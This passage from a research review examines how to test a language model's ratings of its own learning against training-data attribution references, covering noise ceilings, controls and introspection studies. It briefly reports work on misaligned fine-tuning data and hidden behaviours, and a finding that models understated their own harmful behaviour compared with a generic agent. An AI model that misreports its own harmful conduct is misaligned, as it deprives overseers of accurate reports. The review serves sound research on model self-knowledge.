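| Rankings compared | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Query's loss and margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Query's loss and correct-class score | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| One step and influence function | 0.043 | 0.058 |
| Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
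| Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |

The correct-class score is the model's raw output for the right answer, before it converts its outputs to probabilities. The margin is that score minus the highest score of any other class.

One step and five steps ranked the examples almost identically, but the rankings from one step and the influence function were nearly unrelated. For FashionMNIST, approximation error probably doesn't explain the difference. Li and colleagues computed the steps exactly, and influence functions are most accurate for very small changes in an example's weight. In this model, ranking the pictures by the effect of such a change gave almost the same order as ranking them by the effect of removal, with a tau of 0.980 for an extra weight of 0.00001. One step and the influence function disagree mainly because they measure different things. The influence scores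 included damping, which probably raised the agreement because it makes them more like gradient products.

Two measures can have a tau near zero and still agree more than chance about the strongest examples. On FashionMNIST, the top 5% by one step and the top 5% by the influence function shared 38% of their pictures, compared with 5% by chance. In the CIFAR-10 network they shared 28%. In a self-report test that includes a few extreme texts, two references could therefore agree even if they rank the ordinary texts differently.

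These comparisons also use separate pictures as queries. When each example is its own query, the measures agree to some extent automatically, because doubling the length of a gradient without changing its direction quadruples both the first-order estimate and the self-influence. The measures may therefore disagree less in tests where each text is its own query than these values near zero suggest.

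### Reversed signs in the CIFAR-10 network

The near-zero correlations between removal and extra weight in the CIFAR-10 network need a different explanation, since the same comparison gave high values on FashionMNIST. After Li and colleagues put both measures on a common sign convention, the signs matched for 5% of the training pictures at the smaller weight and 11% at the larger, whereas two unrelated measures would match about half the time. A simple sign mistake would also produce few matches, but it would make tau strongly negative rather than near zero.

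Unfinished training could produce this pattern. Suppose removing a picture really raises a query's loss by 0.001, and giving it extra weight lowers the loss by 0.001. If both tests continue training from the same unfinished network, and the further training alone lowers the loss by 0.1, the measured changes are −0.099 and −0.101. The loss falls in both cases, so the removal test makes the picture look harmful and the extra-weight test makes it look helpful. The same would happen for nearly every picture.

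Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, correct for this shift with a control run on the full data. For a given query, the correction subtracts the same number from every example's effect, so it could fix the signs in the CIFAR-10 network but would not change the ranking.

The near-zero tau must have another cause. Perhaps the continued runs ended at slightly different places, and these differences were larger than the effect of one picture in 10,000. The result is therefore weak evidence that removal and extra weight measure different things in a deep network, because the measurement may simply have failed.

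Two measures can also rank examples alike but disagree on the signs of their effects in the model with a single minimum. On FashionMNIST, removing a picture and giving it the smallest extra weight ranked the pictures almost identically, but the signs matched for only 78% of them. A shift of the same size in every picture's effect would explain this too, because it changes the signs of small effects without changing their order. A tester who counts harmful effects as no gain needs correct signs as well as a correct ranking.

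### Changing the behaviour in language models

Exact references are rarely available for language models, but testers can plant examples with known faults. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, each with an answer and an explanation. In 500 of them they replaced the answer with a wrong one, and in another 500 they replaced the explanation with one from a different question. They then tried to find each kind of planted example and measured success by AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve). A random ranking would score about 0.10.

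Scores based on the model's answer found the wrong answers well, with an AUPRC between 0.64 and 0.94, while scores based on the loss on the explanation barely beat chance, at 0.11 to 0.13. The loss on the explanation worked better for finding mismatched explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.596 with it and 0.242 with the answer's margin over the other choices. The model and training data were the same throughout, so a text could matter a lot for one part of a response and hardly at all for another.

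Changing the behaviour being measured also changed the ranking of examples in a study of harmful fine-tuning data. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trained models on four datasets that mixed good examples with misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty arithmetic. They compared ordinary influence functions, which estimate an example's effect on the loss on an answer, with a version that estimates its effect on the strength of an internal direction associated with a trait, such as "evil". Both versions use gradients and EK-FAC. Their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on every dataset except medical advice.

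Two faster methods compare the trait's direction with the model's internal activations on each training example, without using gradients. Their scores generally agreed more with each other and with the trait-based influence scores than with scores from ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the three trait-based methods and ordinary influence functions capture different notions of influence. This is plausible, but correlations between estimates can't show how much of the disagreement is error.

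### Twelve methods on the same documents

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) made a broader comparison of 12 methods. Between them, the methods use gradients, the model's internal states, shared words, and similarity according to separate embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven open language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets covering general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods' scores on 1,000 random documents.

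They calculated rank correlations between the full rankings and tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that use the same kind of information. Between methods that use different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only when methods based on shared words were paired with embedding models. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding models was negligible. These patterns varied little across models and datasets.

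Even methods based on gradients could differ. On general instructions, gradients adjusted for the Adam optimizer and gradients adjusted for curvature predicted each other with only 56% accuracy, 11 to 20 percentage points lower than on the other datasets.

Plain gradient similarity and the curvature-based method predicted each other's choices well, but, in seeming contradiction, the correlation between their full rankings (Kendall's tau) was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the ranking of the whole dataset. However, Kendall's tau is calculated from pairs of documents, so if two methods order 75% of random pairs the same way, tau is 0.5, which is far from negligible.

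A more likely explanation is that the prediction test also gives high scores to reversed rankings. It fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative, so the test can still predict every choice when one method ranks the documents in exactly the opposite order to another. The two gradient methods may therefore agree on some queries and reverse each other on others, which would bring their average correlation close to zero. A reference that reverses the order for some queries cannot replace the original, so a tester should check how the correlation varies between queries as well as its average.

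### When two tests favour the same methods

Tests based on one update and tests based on retraining sometimes rank the same attribution methods highest. In the LoRIF paper, Li and colleagues evaluated methods on GPT2-small using both the LDS, which involves retraining on random subsets, and the tail-patch score, which involves one training step on each query's highest-scoring texts.

Methods with a higher LDS also tended to have a higher tail-patch score, and for most methods the relationship was close to linear. The main exception was a method that compares the model's internal representations and doesn't use gradients. Li and colleagues conclude that the tail-patch score can stand in for the LDS on models too large to retrain repeatedly.

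This is compatible with the near-zero agreement between one step and the influence function on FashionMNIST, because the two comparisons used different kinds of data points. On FashionMNIST, each data point was a training picture, and the comparison tested whether two measures ranked the pictures alike. On GPT2-small, each data point was an attribution method with particular settings, such as how strongly it compresses gradients. Heavy compression loses information that helps on both tests, so the scores can rise and fall together even if an update and a retraining would rank the texts differently.

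Neither the tail-patch score nor the LDS checks whether two ordinary texts are ranked in the right order. The tail-patch score covers only the texts at the top of each ranking. The LDS covers only large groups of texts, which is why *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes the reference for the LDS as expected leave-some-out retraining.

Two methods with equal accuracy can still disagree about most texts. If the scores of two methods have correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂ with the true effects, the correlation between the methods must lie within

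r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

LoRIF and LoGRA both had rank correlations near 0.4 with the effects of removing single texts, but they could still rank the texts very differently. If two methods each have a linear correlation of exactly 0.4 with the truth, the correlation between them can be anywhere from −0.68 to 1. If their errors are unrelated, it is 0.16, and with normally distributed scores the methods order only about 55% of pairs of texts the same way. Even two methods that each have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth could have a correlation of only 0.62 with each other.

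Retraining results for groups of examples can hide such differences. Kowal and colleagues removed the examples that each method scored highest, then retrained the models. Ordinary influence functions and the trait-based version both found examples whose removal made the models less "evil", although the trait-based version worked better. Their scores could still differ for many individual examples, given the correlations of 0.37 to 0.45.

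### Different questions, noise and error

Noise can make two rankings of training examples differ even when they measure the same thing. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) examined the effect of removing a training image, the effect of one additional training step on it, and several gradient-based estimates, all on the same pairs of training and test images. They used small networks and small datasets so that they could cover every pair. For each training image, they compared 50 models trained with it to 50 trained without it, with each set of 50 made up of five checkpoints from each of ten runs.

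For each pair of images, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the average effect differed from zero. A high p-value means chance could easily produce an effect of that size. With varying starting weights, the average p-value for removal was 0.33 on handwritten digits and 0.69 on CIFAR-10. Influence functions gave similar values, 0.35 and 0.58. When only the composition of the batches varied, the average p-value for removal fell to 0.025 on digits but was still 0.49 on CIFAR-10. For a typical pair of CIFAR-10 images, removal was therefore too noisy a reference to show which estimate was right. Pairs with clear effects were rare.

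How well the measures agree also depends on the amount of further training. Wei and colleagues trained finished models further with and without an example, averaged the results over random data orders, and compared them with the estimates of eight gradient-based methods on tables, images and text. Methods that don't use curvature sometimes matched the effects of short further training well, but became less accurate as training continued. The accuracy of influence functions declined less, but never reached the simpler methods' best results.

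The decline occurs partly because a gradient product describes only the first training step, while the comparison also covers later ones. The low accuracy of influence functions is harder to explain, since they should do better as training approaches a new minimum. They never reach the simpler methods' peak accuracy, which suggests error in the approximation, unless the further training always stopped too early.

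The effect of one update on an example and the effect of removing that example disagree even in models where both have exact values, so more accurate calculation would not remove the disagreement. This is the clearest case of two measures that measure different things. More accurate calculation would also not remove the disagreement between ranking examples by their effect on an answer and ranking them by their effect on its explanation.

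If a tester uses self-influence to estimate the effect of removing an example and retraining, the gap between the estimate and the actual effect in the regression is an error. In a deep network, part of the gap can arise because the two measure different quantities, since damped influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the effect of retraining.

Schoenegger and Roth did not compare the scores with retraining, so the low correlations among the 12 methods remain unexplained. Methods based on shared words measure something different from methods based on gradients. Two gradient methods that differ only in how they handle curvature could disagree because they measure different things or because their estimates are inaccurate, and the curvature method used a rough formula for the inverse Hessian. To find out, a tester could carry out the actual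 updates and the actual retraining for a few dozen of the texts, with enough seeds, and check whether the two resulting rankings disagree as much as the estimates do.

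## Testing a model's own ratings against an imperfect reference

Even if a model knew exactly how much each text taught it, its ratings would only partly match a noisy reference. Reliability, the correlation between two independent repetitions of the same measurement, captures the amount of noise. The ratings have a reliability too, because a model may give a text a 6 and then an 8 when the tester rewords the question. If the errors in the ratings and in the reference are unrelated, then

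observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_ratings × R_reference),

where R stands for reliability. Perfect self-knowledge means a true correlation of 1, so the highest correlation a tester can expect to observe is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Averaging raises this ceiling. If one measurement has reliability *r*, the average of *k* measurements has reliability

R_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

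The inputs in the following example are invented. The reference is the effect of removing a text, measured with paired runs that share a seed, and a single paired run has a reliability of 0.05. The standard deviation of the noise in one run is then about 4.4 times that of the real differences between texts. The ratings have a reliability of 0.8. The last two columns describe a model with partial self-knowledge, whose ratings have a true correlation of 0.5 with the effect of removal. They give the correlation the tester would observe and the number of texts needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level:

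| Paired runs per text | Reliability of the reference | Observed, perfect self-knowledge | Observed, partial self-knowledge | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | about 780 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.26 | about 112 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.38 | about 52 |

A tester who used one run per text and observed 0.20 might conclude that the model's ratings of its own learning are inaccurate, but even perfect ratings would score no higher on average.

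Rough measurements of many texts take less computation here than precise measurements of a few. Measuring 780 texts once each requires 780 retrainings, each leaving out one text, while measuring 52 texts 50 times each requires 2,600. The tester still has to measure some texts more than once, because a single run gives no estimate of reliability.

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true correlation but also magnifies the uncertainty. Suppose 200 texts with one paired run each give a correlation of 0.15, and the ceiling is 0.20. The corrected value is 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.41, so the result is compatible with anything from almost no self-knowledge to perfect self-knowledge.

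These formulas are exact for linear correlations but only approximate for ranks. If all the values follow normal distributions, the ceilings of 0.20, 0.53 and 0.76 become Spearman correlations of 0.19, 0.51 and 0.75. The gap can be larger when a few texts have huge effects, because those texts can make the reference look reliable while the order of the ordinary ones is mostly noise. It is safer to find the ceiling by simulation, as Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did in *Strangers to Themselves*, which compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour. They simulated the measurement noise, scored a perfect predictor against the result to get each ceiling, and dropped the cases that were too noisy to give a meaningful order.

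Low reliability for single texts is also a problem in real training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents on domain and difficulty, then flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair went into the training data. One exposure raised a document's likelihood on average, but the rise was rarely enough to identify that document as one the model had trained on. For a whole collection, 13 pairs were enough to give an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on it.

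### A precise reference for the wrong quantity

The gradient norm at a fixed checkpoint is almost perfectly reliable, because repeating the calculation gives nearly the same number. It may still be a poor guide to what the tester wants to know, such as how much an update improves the model's answers about a text's subject. The reference's validity is its correlation with that intended quantity.

Suppose the ratings correlate 0.4 with the reference, and the reference correlates 0.4 with the intended quantity. The correlation between the ratings and the intended quantity could then be anywhere from −0.68 to 1, by the same limits that apply to two attribution methods of equal accuracy.

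Suppose a model's ratings correlate 0.4 with the reference, and the reference correlates 0.4 with the quantity it is meant to measure. The ratings' true correlation with that quantity depends on whether they share the reference's errors. If they don't, the true correlation is 0.4/0.4 = 1, so perfect ratings would produce a result that looks mediocre. But if the ratings and the reference each had a correlation of 0.63 with the shortness of the text, they would correlate about 0.4 with each other even if the model had no information about its own learning.

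A model's ratings can correlate with the reference even if their correlation with how much each example actually teaches is zero. The ratings' correlation with the reference and the reference's correlation with the truth (its validity) are enough to rule this out only if their squares add up to more than 1. If the ratings correlate with the reference at 0.4, the reference needs a validity above 0.92. Few of the measures that take little compute come near that, so the tester has to check directly whether the ratings and the reference share errors.

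### What a model would have to know

When a language model reads a text, it calculates a probability for every next token. Those probabilities determine the starting loss, so the network already contains the information needed to report how surprising the text was, though it may not be able to put it into words. The gradient norm requires a derivative for every parameter, which reading a text does not produce, so a model could only infer the norm from related properties such as surprise and length.

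Complete information about its own predictions would not be enough for a model to give ratings that reliably track gradient norms. Kim's rescaling of weight matrices changed gradient norms without changing predictions. A model would give the same ratings before and after the rescaling, so its ratings could not track the norms in both versions. The rescaling also changes the effect of a plain gradient step. That effect depends on the learning rate too, which the model has no access to unless the question states it.

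The effect of removing an example depends on the other training data, which is unavailable to the model when it rates the example. In the regression, the eight extra examples cut the effect of removing B from 6 to 0.47 and B's undamped self-influence from 2 to 0.4, but left both weights unchanged. The models trained with and without those examples have identical parameters, so no rule that uses only the parameters and the text can give the correct value for both. A language model might estimate that many web pages cover the capital of France and few cover a particular village footpath, but another model could produce the same estimate.

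A model might have a better route to judging the next update, because reading a text already changes its later predictions. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, placed a training example in the prompt before each of 100 test questions. The example's score was the share of questions on which it made the correct answer more likely. They then compared these scores with the gradient product, using test questions from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. The rank correlations were high only when the training examples came from the same collection:

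| Training examples | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Questions without a document | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Questions about a document | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Pretraining text | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Scores from an actual training step agreed with the gradient product in every row, at 0.57 to 0.88, so the weaker agreement was between the effect of reading an example and the effect of training on it. An Alpaca example in the prompt may help mostly by showing the format of a good answer. The method also uses the model's probabilities rather than asking it for a rating, so it shows at most that some of the relevant information is available without gradients.

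### A protocol for one further update

A test of ratings for the next update avoids the problem of unseen data. It can proceed in seven steps:

1. Write down the behaviour, the intervention and the training process, and word the question to match. Li and colleagues, in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, advise comparing methods only with a reference that has the same specification, and ratings need the same care.
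2. Choose a main reference, such as the change in loss on paraphrases after one update. Add a second one with a different specification, such as the effect of removing the text from a short fine-tuning run.
3. Draw the texts at random from the kind of material that the claim will cover, so that most of them are ordinary.
4. Collect the ratings before any update, in a separate conversation for each text, with several wordings of the question.
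5. Repeat the reference measurement with different batch companions or seeds, and calculate both reliabilities and the ceiling.
6. Calculate the rank correlation with and without controls for length, starting loss and topic.
7. Give the same texts and question to another model, and compare its ratings with the same reference.

The second reference needs a separate question because the two answers should differ. If the model has memorized a unique text during fine-tuning, another update on that text will teach it almost nothing, but removing the text from the fine-tuning data could greatly raise the model's loss on it. If the model gives such a text the same rating for both questions, the ratings probably reflect a general impression of importance.

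A model's ratings can't rank training examples if they hardly vary. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0% for every condition. One remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using the single number it prints. Paulo and colleagues did this with the digits 0 to 9 for the model that judged their misaligned answers. Another remedy is to show the model two texts and ask which would teach more. In Blandfort and Pawar's work, forced choices between two situations predicted behaviour better than direct questions about rates, with an average correlation of 0.22 against 0.04.

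The tester should also confirm that the procedure could detect self-knowledge if it existed. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, did this by training a model to give the correct report and testing it with the same procedure as the others. For learning ratings, the tester could fine-tune a copy of the model on measured values for some texts and test it on other texts. Fine-tuning changes the checkpoint, so the tester has to measure the reference again on the fine-tuned copy.

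For texts from earlier stages of training, a tester can use randomized insertion instead of removing one text at a time. The tester collects the ratings first, flips a coin to decide which text of each matched pair enters the training data, and checks whether inserting highly rated texts helps more than inserting others. This gives evidence about groups of texts but can't verify any single rating. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 89% of the average effect remained after the model's full post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, so a tester could still measure such effects in the finished assistant.

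### Length, starting loss and topic

Surprise alone can predict a great deal about what training will do. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned models on a million short sequences and recorded which ones the models could then continue word for word for 50 tokens. They excluded the sequences that a model could already reproduce. They then tried to predict the result from properties of the sequences measured on the original model. The scores below are for Pythia-1.4B on six datasets. They give the chance of ranking a memorized sequence above another one, where guessing would score 0.5:

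| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| How well the text compresses | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| Average loss and its variation between tokens | 0.87 to 0.995 |
| Gradient norm and loss change after one step | 0.82 to 0.999 |
| All of these | 0.90 to 0.999 |

On conversations with chatbots, the loss did better than the gradient measures. A model whose ratings only tracked its loss could therefore appear to predict its future learning well. But the sequences a model memorizes are not necessarily the ones that teach it the most. Some of the memorized sequences started with a low loss, so the model needed only a small update to reproduce them. Others started with a high loss, which fell quickly after one step in some cases and slowly in others.

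A partial correlation estimates what remains after a control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ratings and reference correlate 0.5 with each other and that each correlates 0.6 with starting loss. The partial correlation is

(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.22.

Most of the model's apparent knowledge of how much a text teaches it would then be knowledge of how surprising the text is. Surprising texts often do have more to teach, so controlling for starting loss also removes a legitimate way of getting the answer right. The tester should report the figures with and without this control, because the relevant one depends on the claim. Only the controlled figure supports a claim that the model can judge its learning beyond noticing surprise.

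The tester needs to check for length bias in their own data, because its direction varies. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) says that LESS scales gradients to equal size to keep long answers from dominating, whereas Xia and colleagues found that unscaled gradient products favoured short ones. Topic is harder to reduce to a number, but the tester can limit comparisons to texts on the same topic, or build pairs that match on topic, length and starting loss but differ in how much the update helped.

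### Ratings from an outsider

A model's ratings are not evidence that it has special access to itself if another model can predict the reference equally well from the text alone. Singh and colleagues make ruling this out their first condition for introspection, and they re-examined a study that failed to meet it. In that study, a model had to predict labels derived from its own internal activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input representations, before any of the network's layers had processed them, and these classifiers matched or beat the model. When they used arbitrary labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

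Blandfort and Pawar applied outsider controls to predictions of behaviour, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. Across nine evaluations and models from six laboratories, the average correlations with measured behaviour were:

| Who makes the prediction, and from what | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, from its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
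| Another model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, from the exact questions, averaged | 0.35 |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself did not. Without the other rows, 0.24 might have looked like modest self-knowledge. A test of learning ratings needs the same comparison, including asking how much a text would teach a typical language model. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models understated their own harmful behaviour compared with that of a generic agent, so their ratings of how much they would learn from harmful texts may be similarly biased.

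The outsider comparison is informative only if the texts teach different models different amounts. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the reliable variation as

1 − (r_others / c)²,

where r_others is the correlation between the model's measured values and the average for other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling. With an invented correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.8, the share is 0.44. In their data it ranged from about 0.04 for accuracy on school and professional subjects, where models find the same ones hard, to about 0.97 for some tests of agents. If the share is close to zero for a set of texts, a model could rate its own learning perfectly without knowing anything particular about itself.

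A crossover design deliberately creates differences in how much the same text teaches two copies of a model. The tester writes 200 short texts about invented facts, then fine-tunes one copy on half of them and the other on the rest. Both copies then rate how much each of the 200 texts would teach them in the next update. Each text should teach more to the copy that has not trained on it, and the tester checks that it does. Length, topic and style cannot explain why the two copies rate the same text differently, and a model given only the text cannot predict which copy will rate it higher. The copies could still succeed just by recognizing texts they trained on, so a stronger claim requires comparing texts with equal starting losses.

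### What existing studies suggest

No preprint available by early December 2026 appears to test a model's ratings of its own learning against loss changes, gradient norms, influence functions or retraining. Published work covers parts of the problem, and informal tests may exist on blogs and forums.

The closest comparison of ratings with influence scores comes from Paulo and colleagues, who asked a language model to judge their bad-advice examples on wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence of tone. Overconfidence and wrongness correlated moderately with influence on misalignment. However, selecting training data by the judge's scores changed the rate of misaligned answers less than selecting it with EK-FAC did. The judge was rating properties of the text, not its own learning, so the result shows what an outside reader can achieve and gives a baseline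 that a self-report would have to beat.

A model's ratings of importance can also fail on tasks that don't involve training. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) inferred which information 13 models treat as important from what the models kept in summaries of different lengths. The models were highly consistent in what they kept, but asking them what was important did not reveal those priorities. Importance for a summary may have little to do with importance for learning, but this result is a reason not to assume that what a model calls important matches how it behaves.

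*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) has the most encouraging results, from models trained to have particular preferences. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices by 100 fictional characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each character weighed five attributes by random amounts that never appeared in the training data. The researchers estimated the weights the models had learned from new choices, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported and estimated weights had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 for the two models. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the results. After training on correct reports for half of the characters, the models reached 0.74 and 0.75 on the other half.

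These models reported what they had learned, but nobody asked which of the 5,000 training choices they had learned it from. The same limit applies to *Introspection Adapters*, in which Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes fine-tuned models describe behaviours they have acquired. On a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, an automated investigator using the add-on identified the behaviour in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. A model could describe a new behaviour correctly without having any record of which texts produced it.

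A model's reports about individual texts can be checked when the texts are in the prompt, because testing the effect of removing one takes only a few extra runs. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models a question with a suggested answer and asked them to name any information they had relied on. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it and gave the same answer in at most one of four runs without it. Eleven frontier models had balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.66. This measure averages the accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, and guessing scores 0.50. Nine of the models named only 1–31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71% of them, but it also named 65% of the non-influential ones.

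A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scored 0.76 to 0.89 in the same study, even though it uses no knowledge of the model. When the answer agrees, the rule cannot tell whether the model would have given it anyway, and those cases matter most. In a test of learning ratings, a rule based on surprise or length could also score well without any knowledge of the model, so the tester should score such rules alongside the model. Training on the results of actually removing suggestions raised four open models to between 0.85 and 0.90, and it also helped them distinguish among cases in which the answer agreed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly reports that training models on the measured effects of prompt edits helped them predict whether removing a hint would change their answer. Training on measured learning effects could plausibly help too, but a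 text's effect on the parameters is further from anything the model can observe.

Tests of whether models notice changes to their own activations have had mixed results. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Across more than 11,000 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models' answers separated the two at a rate of 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. A simple classifier that read the activations was right 95.8% of the time in one model and 75% in another. In a third model, the yes-or-no answer never varied, but the stated confidence separated the cases at a rate of 0.647, which is another reason to collect graded ratings.

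Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found much better reports in an easier task. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B to choose which one. Its accuracy was 89.6% for a large change at the first layer and 37.7% for a change of the same relative size at layer 6, where chance was 11.1%. After only 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model was still guessing, but a classifier could already find the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. Information can therefore be present in a network long before the model can report it, so failing one test does not show that a model is generally unable to report on itself. Successful reports can also have more than one explanation. When Singh and colleagues used unusual prompts to push four open models towards a concept, the models often reported that someone had altered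 their activations.

These studies give little reason to expect that a model can accurately rate how much it learns if it is asked for a number without training for the task. There is some reason to expect its ratings to improve after training on measured values, but the studies do not show how large the correlation would be.

### Which reference fits which claim

The claim a tester wants to make determines the reference and the controls that must accompany it:

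| Claim about the ratings | Suitable reference | Control or limit |
|---|---|---|
| They track how surprising a text is to this model | Starting loss at the checkpoint that gives the ratings | Length, and another model's ratings |
| They track the size of the next plain gradient step | Gradient norm at that checkpoint | Length and starting loss; the result depends on how the model stores its parameters |
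| They predict how much the next update improves the text's own wording | Fall in the text's loss after one update with the stated optimizer | Starting loss |
| They predict what the next update teaches beyond the wording | Change in loss on paraphrases and consequences | Unrelated prompts with the same answer |
| They predict what the model will retain | Loss with and without the update after further identical training | A stated number of further steps |
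| They identify texts that a fine-tuned model would have done worse without | Retraining without each text, averaged over seeds | Noise ceiling, and joint removal of duplicates |
| They identify pretraining texts behind an answer | Influence scores such as EK-FAC | Retraining checks in a smaller run; weak evidence for single texts |
| They are useful for choosing training data | Performance after training on high-rated and low-rated selections | Selections of equal size, and random selection |
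| They show special access to the model's own learning | The reference for the specific kind of learning claimed | Outsider ratings and the crossover design |
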